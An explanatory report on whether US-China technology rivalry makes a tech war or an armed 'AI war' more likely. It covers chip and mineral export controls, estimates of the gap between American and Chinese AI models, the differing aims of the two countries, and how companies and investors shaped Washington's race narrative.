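# Does technology rivalry between the United States and China make an AI war or a tech war more likely?

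## What is meant by an AI race, a tech war and an AI war?

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI). Washington limits exports to China of the advanced computer chips that AI runs on and the machines that make them, and Beijing limits exports to the United States of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Many American officials and business leaders describe this rivalry as a race. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* recounts that the White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

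An AI race is a competition to build or deploy more capable AI before a rival does. The term is vague unless it specifies the competitors and their goal. Two American companies can race for customers without government involvement, and two governments can race to put existing AI models into their armies. The race narrative is the claim, common in speeches and policy, that the United States and China are in a contest for AI dominance that only one of them can win. People can believe this even if no such contest exists, and countries can also compete without announcing it. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, describes a widespread sense in Washington and Beijing that the winner will take everything, and adds that nobody involved has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

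### Three outcomes that people confuse

Two states are in a tech war when they use export bans, investment limits, blacklists and mineral controls, but not military force, to hold back each other's technology. The United States and China are already in one, so the open question is how much worse it will get. That depends on how many more goods they restrict, whether they draw in other countries, and whether they can still agree on truces.

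The main instrument is the export control, a government rule that bans the sale of certain goods or services abroad or requires a licence for it. On 30 November 2026 China announced that exporters of some advanced robots will need licences from 29 December, a few months after the United States had restricted some foreign robots, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026). Among walking robots, the rule covers those that can reach 20 kilometres an hour, as CNA's *China imposes export controls on certain robots, Unitree shares plunge* explains, and it also covers some of the software that steers them. A licence rule is looser than a ban because officials can approve, delay or refuse a sale, and can change their minds when relations worsen.

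An AI war is an armed conflict caused by rivalry over AI. None has happened. One could begin if a state bombed its rival's data centres, the buildings full of chips where companies train and run AI, because it feared the AI about to be developed there. It could also begin with a fight over the factories that make the chips.

Militaries already use AI in wars that did not start over AI, including Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American attack on Iran. *The Great AI Game* (Späth 2026), a study from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, describes Ukrainian drones that carry their own cameras and processors, so they can lock onto a moving target and hit it after the enemy has jammed the pilot's radio link. It also describes the opening American strikes on Iran in February 2026, when the Pentagon's Maven system, which drew on the American company Anthropic's model Claude, helped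 planners pick more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

A war is an AI war, rather than just a war fought with AI, if it would not have broken out had neither side cared who led in the technology. Some cases will be mixed. Beijing's claim to Taiwan is decades older than modern AI, so a war over the island would count as an AI war only to the extent that chips had affected whether or when it began.

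The risk of an AI war need not rise with the risk of a tech war. A harsher tech war might make an AI war less likely by leaving one side too far behind to threaten the other, or more likely by persuading the weaker side that it was running out of time to act.

### Chips, minerals and who needs whom

A chip is a sliver of silicon with billions of microscopic switches that together do arithmetic, and AI needs an enormous amount of arithmetic. The model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers. Its developer trains it by running text, images and code through it and repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the output improves. Answering a user's question takes arithmetic too. AI chips do huge numbers of simple multiplications at the same time. Smaller switches use less electricity per calculation, and more of them fit on a chip. Older chips can do the same calculations, but the developer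 needs more chips, more power and more time.

This processing power is called compute. According to Späth, training accounted for about three quarters of the demand for data-centre capacity in 2025 and running finished models for the rest. He expects running models to overtake training by 2030. Developers in a country short of chips can therefore train fewer and smaller models, and serve fewer people with the models they have.

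No country makes an advanced chip alone. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the chips that AI developers want, and they pay other companies, nearly always TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), to manufacture them. Späth puts TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at 92%, a figure that comes from a 2021 estimate and is best read as "almost all". Samsung of South Korea makes most of the rest. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company that supplies nearly all the world's lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with light. ASML's machines contain American parts, which helps Washington press the Dutch government to refuse licences for sales to China.

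The United States can restrict China's supply at several points, but it needs Dutch and Taiwanese companies to do so. Chinese manufacturers have found partial workarounds. They get similar results by combining several older machines, though less reliably and at extra cost, which the state can cover. A team of former ASML engineers has also built a copy of the company's most advanced type of machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. As of June 2026, it was unclear whether the copy fully worked.

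China's leverage is in raw materials, at the other end of the supply chain. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and electronics. It also refines about 90% of the world's supply, so even ore mined elsewhere tends to pass through Chinese plants. China holds a similar position in some lesser-known minerals, including gallium, used in radar and power electronics, and germanium, used in infrared lenses and optical fibre. It produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, more germanium than any other country, about 80% of natural graphite and 36% of mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

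The same newspaper reports that China's mineral controls helped push Washington to back down in the trade war of 2025. Späth sees an imbalance that favours Beijing, because China can shut off rare earths without asking an ally, while American influence over ASML lasts only as long as the Netherlands relies on the United States.

### Why the stakes look so high

Much of the heat in the debate comes from the belief that AI is heading toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in almost every field. Some strategists fear that the first state to control such systems would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival.

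A state that comes second could lose its independence if AI gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, but would lose only some growth and market share if AI is more like electricity or the computer. The risk of war depends more on what leaders believe than on which view is correct. Even if it is mistaken, a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage next year has a motive for a preventive attack, meaning an attack made now because the rival is expected to be much stronger later.

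Tension can also build without any such prize. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Brookings' *US-China relations in the age of artificial intelligence*, from Trump's first term, held that the two countries were already in an acute security dilemma. It warned that as AI entered weapons, each government might take innovation under state control and hide more of its work, so the other would know less about it.

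Chip controls fit the pattern. American officials see them as protecting a lead, while Chinese officials can see them as an attempt to keep China weak. In late 2025 Beijing began requiring its chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new production lines from domestic suppliers, which American officials may see as preparation for a longer fight. A spiral is a series of such rounds that leaves both sides more hostile than either wanted.

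### The question, and the chain of claims behind it

The United States and China would be rivals even without AI. They disagree about Taiwan, the South China Sea, tariffs and influence in Asia and beyond, and these disputes alone carry some risk of economic conflict and of war. The question is what rivalry over technology adds to those risks. Answering it means comparing the probability of each outcome in the actual world with its probability in an imagined world where the two states compete only over territory, trade and influence.

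The rivalry may make a tech war much more likely while barely changing the likelihood of an armed war. It could even make an armed war less likely, since two countries that need each other's chips and minerals have more to lose by fighting. For a war that starts over something else, the rivalry may affect the weapons used more than the likelihood of war, because armies that compete to adopt AI will use it in any war they fight.

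Nobody can observe a world without the technology rivalry, so any answer has to rest on theory, historical parallels and judgement about particular events. Even the tech war is hard to separate from the wider trade dispute. The current truce covers both tariffs and mineral controls, and some restrictions may be bargaining chips in a trade dispute that would exist without the rivalry.

People who fear that the technology rivalry leads to war usually have a sequence in mind:

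1. Domestic groups promote a race. Companies, investors and advisers tell the government that the country must win, out of conviction, interest or both. Anthropic, for example, argues that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and credits American export controls with protecting their advantage in compute.
2. Developers race. Each company hurries to build stronger models and buy more chips because it fears that a competitor will get there first.
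3. Each state believes the other is racing. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that Americans go on describing China as catching up although tests keep placing its models months behind. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers want AI spread through industry and services and do not have AGI as their goal.
4. Restrictions escalate. Each government answers the other's controls with wider ones, in what Foreign Affairs calls a snowball effect.
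5. A crisis turns violent. The same article suggests that a cornered China might look for leverage in places such as the Taiwan Strait.

Any step in this sequence may fail to lead to the next. Domestic groups push both for and against restrictions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for example, vocally opposes strict chip controls. A government may conclude that its rival is behind or has a different goal. Truces can halt the restrictions, and a crisis can end in talks.

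If each of the five links had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance of happening. At 80% per link, it would have about a 33% chance. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how two careful people who disagree modestly about every step can disagree widely about how likely war is.

Conflict could also start outside this chain. A crisis over Taiwan could turn violent even if no company had ever lobbied for a race. The links also reinforce one another, since each new restriction gives the other side another reason to believe it is in a race.

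### The position in December 2026

American companies make the most capable AI models. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. Those data run to December 2025, and measurements from 2026 fall in the same range. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, placed DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated at the time, about eight months behind the leading American ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind on hacking skills.

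ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six to seven months behind American AI overall, plus about two more months because American companies often wait months to release their strongest models. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months as export controls take hold and American companies crack down on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

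Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, by contrast, declared the gap "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7% ahead in March (Business Today, 2026). The findings differ partly because one measures a lead in test scores and the other a delay in months. If each new model beats the last by a few per cent, a 2.7% lead can represent half a year of work. But the Stanford report also found that the two countries had traded first place since early 2025, which directly contradicts Epoch AI's record. The later tests, which cover several skills, support a gap of six to nine months.

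The American lead is far wider in computing power. ChinaTalk reports that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months, but that distillation halves that lead.

The trade truce that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 is holding and expires on 10 January 2027. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, but has kept its general licence rules and its ban on sales for American military use.

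Relations between the United States and China are strained. In November Washington tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. Beijing said this broke understandings between Trump and Xi, and warned of countermeasures. The Trump administration has since proposed a 20% tariff on a large share of Chinese exports, which could rise to 40% if talks fail. Fakti does not expect the tariff to take effect before February or March (*New US Tariffs Threaten Truce with China*). Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

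## Are the United States and China racing towards the same thing?

Two competitors are in a race only if they want the same prize and hurry because of each other. Many people in Washington assume that the prize is AGI and that Beijing wants it as badly as they do. Official plans are one check on this assumption, but governments boast and conceal, so their actions are a useful second check. A government determined to build AGI first would put its money into the largest models, gather scarce chips in a few places, guard its best work and refuse to sell its rival anything useful, and neither country does all of this.

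### American aims and American conduct

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the commission's 2024 report, which recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was a secret, publicly funded US programme during the Second World War with the single goal of building an atomic bomb. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely, who posts on LessWrong as garrison, found nothing in the report to support this. That is some evidence against Helberg's claim, since the commissioners were asking for a very expensive programme and had good reason to include any supporting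 evidence they had.

Fear of losing a race to AGI shaped policy under President Biden. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (May 2026), senior officials came to believe after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 that AGI might arrive soon and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that officials who had worried about anyone misusing advanced AI came to worry about China in particular. They settled on helping American companies reach AGI while slowing China down with export controls.

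President Trump kept the language of a race but changed the goal. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes the opening of the July 2025 AI Action Plan, in which the White House declared a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, cloud services and models sold as a package. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a distraction. A country can lead this contest for customers and influence without building AGI.

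The administration has loosened chip controls, allowing Nvidia to sell the H200, a powerful AI chip, to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take such decisions as a sign that Washington has not consistently behaved as if it were in a race. A government that expected the first country with AGI to rule the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the chips to build it. The sales make more sense in a race for customers. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. Phenomenal World (2025) describes the same shift from withholding chips to exporting the whole American AI stack, and traces it partly to technology companies that could no longer increase their profits under the controls. The government has not settled on one approach, and its November 2026 rule on Chinese use of overseas data centres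 moved back towards denying China access.

American companies do most of the work towards AGI, using private money. The table compares their spending with Chinese figures. The companies' spending plans are those Chan (2026) gave Congress. The estimates for investors come from Enikos' *Σι Τζινπίνγκ*, a Greek summary of a New York Times report from September 2026. The amounts cover different periods and kinds of spending, so they allow only a rough comparison of scale.

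| Who spends | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned spending | $650 billion | 2026 | Chan |
| Private investors in American AI | $285 billion | 2025 | Enikos |
| Alibaba, planned AI investment | over $53 billion | three years | Chan |
| Chinese state-guided funds, investment in AI companies | over $184 billion | 2000 to 2023 | Enikos |

Alibaba's plan comes to about $18 billion a year, roughly a ninth of what each of the four American companies will spend on average in 2026. The gap is wider for younger companies. Zhipu, a Beijing developer now called Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, when Transformer added it up, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

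### What China's plans ask for

China's cabinet, the State Council, published its main AI plan in 2017, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence and technology circles took it as the start of a contest. Qian thinks Americans often mistake such ambitions, usually from central policy documents, for achievements. They can also misread the ambition itself. Chan describes the 2017 plan and its successor, the AI+ Initiative, as programmes to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices.

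AI+ is China's fullest AI strategy, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Transformer compares it to Internet+, a 2015 programme to spread online services through the economy. Its most urgent purposes are to raise economic growth and cope with an ageing population. Officials at the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, have likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A government that sees AI this way wants it used throughout the economy, and gains little from having the single most powerful model.

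China's 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions AGI. The government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", a phrase that commits it to no method, budget or date. The Chinese term is also milder than the English one and can mean AI with many uses. Leading Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will get there and thinks a general intelligence must have a body and act in the physical world.

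*China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) reports that an expert from a leading Chinese university told foreign colleagues much the same at a meeting in Tokyo in December 2025. The expert said that some people in China are interested in AGI, but that the idea drives neither Communist Party policy nor most investment. One scholar's remarks at a diplomatic gathering would be weak evidence alone, but these carry some weight because they agree with the plans and with the way the state uses its resources.

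The best evidence is how the Chinese government handles chips. Training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips working together on one job. China has too few of them, and those it has are spread among competing companies. A government set on reaching AGI first would steer those chips, or access to them, to one or two projects. Transformer found no concerted effort to do this. Local governments help, but on a small scale. Enikos reports that in one technology park outside Beijing, the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

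Low spending is weaker evidence, because it may reflect what Chinese companies can afford and buy more than what they want. The head of DeepSeek, the company behind China's best-known models, has said that money was never the problem and that American bans on chips were. One side quoted this remark in a debate on chip controls reported by IT Brief New Zealand. The state's investments are more informative. Beijing has set up a $138 billion venture capital fund, and Chan names robots and other AI that acts in the physical world as one of its key targets. Large sums are available, and officials have chosen to spend much of them on industry.

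### Chinese companies that do want AGI

The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all named AGI as a goal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) goes further and counts Alibaba among the companies that explicitly aim at superintelligence. In October 2025, NBC News reported that some Americans had noticed Chinese talk of superintelligence. For a while, these statements could be explained as marketing, since the companies spent so much less than their American competitors.

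In July 2026 Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees that the company would concentrate for the next two years on AI that can improve itself. Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), which republishes a Wall Street Journal report, calls the effort the Touch High Project. Self-improvement is the usual explanation of how a small lead could become decisive, because AI that does AI research could build better AI, which would do the research even faster. Tang also promised billions of dollars for safety work, including research into how models reach their decisions.

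The Chinese government itself reacted to an American advance that year. Anthropic had released Mythos, a model that finds security flaws in software without human help. *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese officials feared someone could turn it into an offensive cyber weapon. China had no access to the model, and Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August Z.ai announced that it had done so, but this was overstated, since its GLM-5.3 still trailed American models by months on hacking skills. This is the clearest case so far of the Chinese government hurrying its companies because of something an American company had built. Officials wanted a particular ability with obvious military and intelligence uses, and did not announce a programme to build AGI.

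Official language has hardened too. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described AI as the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In the same week American executives, led by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development of the most advanced models while keeping China behind. A foreign ministry spokesman called this fearmongering, and an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called it self-serving. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, a Chinese standards body published an updated safety framework on the same day as the editorial, warning that AI was tending towards "recursive self-improvement". Chinese regulators evidently take this possibility seriously as a hazard to control, which is as consistent with wanting the technology as with fearing it.

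### "The most dangerous fiction"

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a book chapter published in 2026, the University of Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the race to superintelligence between the United States and China began as a fiction and largely remains one. He reasons that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. The claim that China is trying to win a race to AGI, he argues, comes almost entirely from the West and does not match how Chinese leaders talk about AI or develop it. He says the race to AGI that does exist is between companies, most of them American. Rendall and colleagues quote his verdict that the narrative is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", many of whom profit from it. He wrote the chapter before Mythos and the Touch High Project, since Amadori and colleagues quoted it at length in 2025.

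He argues that the two governments are not currently both trying to reach superintelligence first. He does not claim that superintelligence is impossible or unimportant, and he thinks it plausible that AI could at some point let the leading country hold its lead indefinitely.

The evidence for the period in which he wrote supports him well. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues found no obvious public sign that China was trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also saw nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. An article in Transformer agrees with him, but it is weaker as independent support because he and its author are writing a paper together on the same subject. Graylin takes a more moderate view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, arguing that the competition and its risks are real, but that describing it as a race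 to a finish line at AGI is incomplete and makes for poor strategy.

### The case that the race is real

Beijing could be hiding its aims. Officials write public plans with foreign readers in mind, and a document from 2017 is a poor guide to what China's leaders think in 2026, as Lovely concedes. But a secret project on the scale of the largest American ones would leave traces, such as bulk purchases of chips, new power lines and prominent researchers who stop publishing. Chinese companies instead mostly publish detailed technical reports and release their models' weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, so that anyone can download and run the models. A government that saw these models as the key to world power would probably not let companies give them away. China loses little by allowing this while American models are better, though, and Beijing could end it with one order.

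A stronger reply is that Beijing could change its aims quickly. It took only months to react to Mythos. On a visit to the technology park in February 2026, Xi Jinping told businesspeople and researchers that China's advantage lay in the state's ability to pick a strategic goal and concentrate resources on it. He could pick AGI, but he could not quickly make up the shortage of chips. Take the sixteenfold American lead in compute, and suppose that four American companies hold equal shares of the American total. If Beijing pooled all the compute of China's leading developers, the combined project would have about a quarter as much as one of those American companies. A Chinese sprint would therefore start far behind and depend on better methods, copying or a sudden supply of chips.

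China may also want AGI without needing to be first. Arbel and Tokson point out that knowledge in AI leaks. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models to reason at length before answering, and kept the method secret. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, partly because o1 had shown that the approach worked. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects Chinese companies to be well placed to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. For a country with few chips, following takes fewer resources than leading and may bring most of the benefit.

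That strategy fails if a lead keeps growing on its own. Amadori and colleagues describe the view that self-improving AI will make a head start of months permanent. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns to research, and think that limits on hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would hold the leader back long enough for others to start the same process. But they note that some technologies are hard to copy, citing stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography, where leads have lasted for decades. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly argues that neither country can achieve true dominance.

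China's present approach of following is sensible if leads in AI fade. But if they compound, Beijing has a strong reason to sprint once it believes that self-improvement has begun, and its calm in 2025 would tell us little about how it will act in 2027. The projects at Z.ai therefore matter more than the wording of the Five-Year Plan, because they are the most likely way for Chinese leaders to learn from people they trust that self-improvement works.

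China need not seek AGI to seek military advantage. *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that competition for AI dominance is already under way and cannot be avoided. It finds that both countries regard AI as potentially decisive in future wars, through targeting, logistics and autonomous weapons, and it urges Washington to extend its lead as far as possible. This argument doesn't depend on what Beijing thinks about superintelligence, which the paper treats as theoretical. It is a good answer to anyone who denies that the two countries are competing, but it doesn't refute Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, because armies can compete over drones and targeting software while only one country's companies race to build AGI.

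### The races under way

American companies mainly compete with each other to build the most capable model, while Chinese companies try to catch up. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as newer American models came out, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). American companies have to watch such challengers, but they set their pace mostly by each other. The Chinese companies also have fewer people. Qian estimates that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and finds that Chinese companies pay roughly an eighth of American salaries. Some Chinese companies now share the American goal of AGI, but their government has not adopted it.

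Both countries are fully in the race for adoption, because both governments have written it into their plans. The White House wants the world to run on American technology. Beijing wants AI throughout its own economy first, and Chinese companies are winning users abroad by giving models away. Downloads of Chinese models have overtaken those of American ones on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Chan notes that Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. American companies earn far more from their models. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on adoption to shortages in industry as well as government policy. This rivalry can produce tariffs, bans and disputes over standards, but it gives neither side much reason to use force, since a country that loses customers one year can win them back the next.

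In chips, the two countries have conflicting goals. China wants to make every part of the supply chain at home, while the United States wants to stay ahead and keep the best equipment out of Chinese hands. Chan calls the Chinese effort "Manhattan Project-like", the same comparison the commission used for the AGI effort it wanted from Washington. In the latest Five-Year Plan, the leadership calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls. Chinese chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, where Nvidia had held 90% or more before 2023. Chinese manufacturers aim to raise their output of advanced chips fivefold within one to two years. Chan traces the urgency to American restrictions on Huawei and on Dutch lithography machines during Trump's first term, and then to the controls of 2022 and 2023. Each government is hurrying because of the other more clearly in chips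 than in any of the other contests.

Both countries are also racing to use AI in their militaries, though outsiders know much less about this race. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has ordered AI into a range of military systems on the principle that "speed wins", and has accepted the risk of imperfect control. Chan denies that Beijing is pursuing AGI, but says clearly that China's armed forces and security agencies have long sought AI for attack and defence. The showroom in the technology park that Xi visited displays chips for use in nuclear missiles. Neither side can measure the other's progress with any confidence because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles.

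## How do technology companies and investors shape national strategy?

There is little public evidence that Beijing set out to win a race to AGI, but many people in Washington came to believe it, partly persuaded by companies with money at stake. These companies and their executives sat on official commissions, paid for research, took government posts, sold software to the Pentagon and financed election campaigns. But they want different things from rivalry with China. Nvidia, one of the richest, has spent years trying to sell its chips there.

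The most direct study of this influence is *When the chips are down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim. Liu set out much of the material in Transformer, the AI policy publication that Hashim edits. Liu uses a historian's method, tracing what executives and lobbyists have told Congress, officials and the public since 2017, what their companies stood to gain, and how people and money moved between companies, foundations and government. *When the chips are down* finds that the industry used the race narrative to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation, aims that have little in common.

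In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, gave an early example of a technology executive citing competition with China to argue against regulation. Testifying to the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had harvested Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would cause the country to fall behind its Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square in an effort to court the Chinese government.

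Evidence like this shows who argued for what and who gained, but not what the government would have done without the lobbying. Liu also collects cases in which companies invoked China without counting the times the tactic failed, so the article doesn't show how often it works. Transformer discloses a stake of its own, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the think tanks in the story. Liu still names those think tanks, and acknowledges that some people who promote the race sincerely believe in it.

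### How the 2022 chip controls came about

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. All four companies could expect more business if the government bought more AI. According to Transformer's summary, the commission's 2021 report called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal money for research, closer ties between the Pentagon and commercial suppliers, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. By 2024 the Pentagon's requests for AI money had risen, but by far less than fivefold.

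In October 2022, the Biden administration imposed export controls that restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. WIRED, cited by Transformer, traced the key work to a few people whose careers had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, and in the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked for Schmidt's commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, went on to advise the White House on technology.

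Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs, funded much of these people's policy network, including CSET, the RAND Corporation, an older policy research institute, and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The foundation had also granted OpenAI $30 million, and its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic's staff in 2025.

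Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review, traces the thinking behind the controls to advocates of compute governance, the idea that whoever controls advanced chips can control who builds powerful AI. He emphasizes an autumn 2022 speech in which Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, listed computing among the technologies on which national security depends. Over the next two years, the United States imposed further restrictions on Chinese companies.

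Commercial interest does not explain this episode well, because the controls cost American chip designers and toolmakers sales in one of their largest markets. The people who shaped the controls came from research institutes and a foundation that worried about global catastrophes, and they succeeded by supplying ideas and staff. A government with few AI specialists of its own will rely on whoever has trained some, and the foundation had trained many of them. Supporters of the controls can say that the foundation was preparing people for a problem that few others had noticed.

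AI developers had more to gain from the export controls than chipmakers did, because the controls hold back their Chinese competitors. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has long called for tighter controls. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente" of democracies, an idea he credited to a RAND draft. The allies would expand their AI quickly, deny rivals the chips needed to keep up, and offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they became democracies. Countries that refused would face a military superior to their own. Anthropic would profit from such a policy, but Amodei may also believe in it, and a donation or a contract would reveal little about which motive was behind it.

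Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the survival of the free world depended on beating China to AGI, and he called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. He then started a hedge fund that bought shares in energy, chip and data-centre companies. *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites’ Impunity* (2026), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reports that the fund reached $45 billion before it collapsed in the summer of 2026. It argues that the rivalry is a convenient shield for an industry that both parties' voters have turned against. Aschenbrenner published his argument before he had the fund, which suggests he wasn't only trying to attract investors, but the fund then gave him a financial reason not to change his mind.

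### Officials and contractors

President Trump brought in a different group, with ties to technology companies and their investors. Before joining the White House, David Sacks was an executive at PayPal and invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and xAI, according to Transformer. Sriram Krishnan was a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Michael Kratsios, another of Trump's senior technology officials, came from Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon. Jacob Helberg, who as a commissioner had told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, became an under secretary of state and is an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. Vice President JD Vance once worked for one of the investor Peter Thiel's firms, and Thiel put $15 million into his 2022 Senate campaign.

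Company donations to Trump's inauguration fund were small, though they attracted a lot of attention. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to a fund that raised $239 million, so together they gave 2.5% of the total. Appointments probably matter much more than donations of this size, because officials, unlike donors, take part in policy decisions. The appointees with ties to industry favoured deregulation and the export of American chips, so those ties pushed policy towards more trade with China in the technology that Biden's team had tried hardest to withhold.

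Defence contractors have the most straightforward interest in China being seen as a threat, because their sales depend on what the armed forces think they need. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, has said that either the United States will own AI or China and Russia will. Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after attending Trump's inauguration, he took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Scale AI had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir has won contracts worth up to $10 billion. A British arms manufacturer made a similar case to its government before the naval scare of 1909.

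More companies now have this interest. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a research paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describes a boom in defence technology and the rise of "patriotic tech", in which the boundary between civilian and military companies blurs. She expects these trends to make competition over AI more a matter of national security and to draw in more countries. Start-ups that sell only to Western militaries lack the commercial reasons that consumer technology companies once had to stay on friendly terms with Beijing.

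### China as an argument against regulation

OpenAI has invoked China since its early years. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, its chief executive Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's 2025 comments to the White House on its AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal. The company cited the need to beat China as a reason to build data centres faster, use more AI in government and relax copyright rules on training data. Data centres plausibly affect which country leads in AI, but the copyright request is harder to take at face value, since it would save OpenAI as much money even if China had no AI industry.

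In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to object because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, mainly objecting that it singled out large models regardless of how people used them. His stated objection was not about China, so the veto is weak evidence that talk of China changes decisions.

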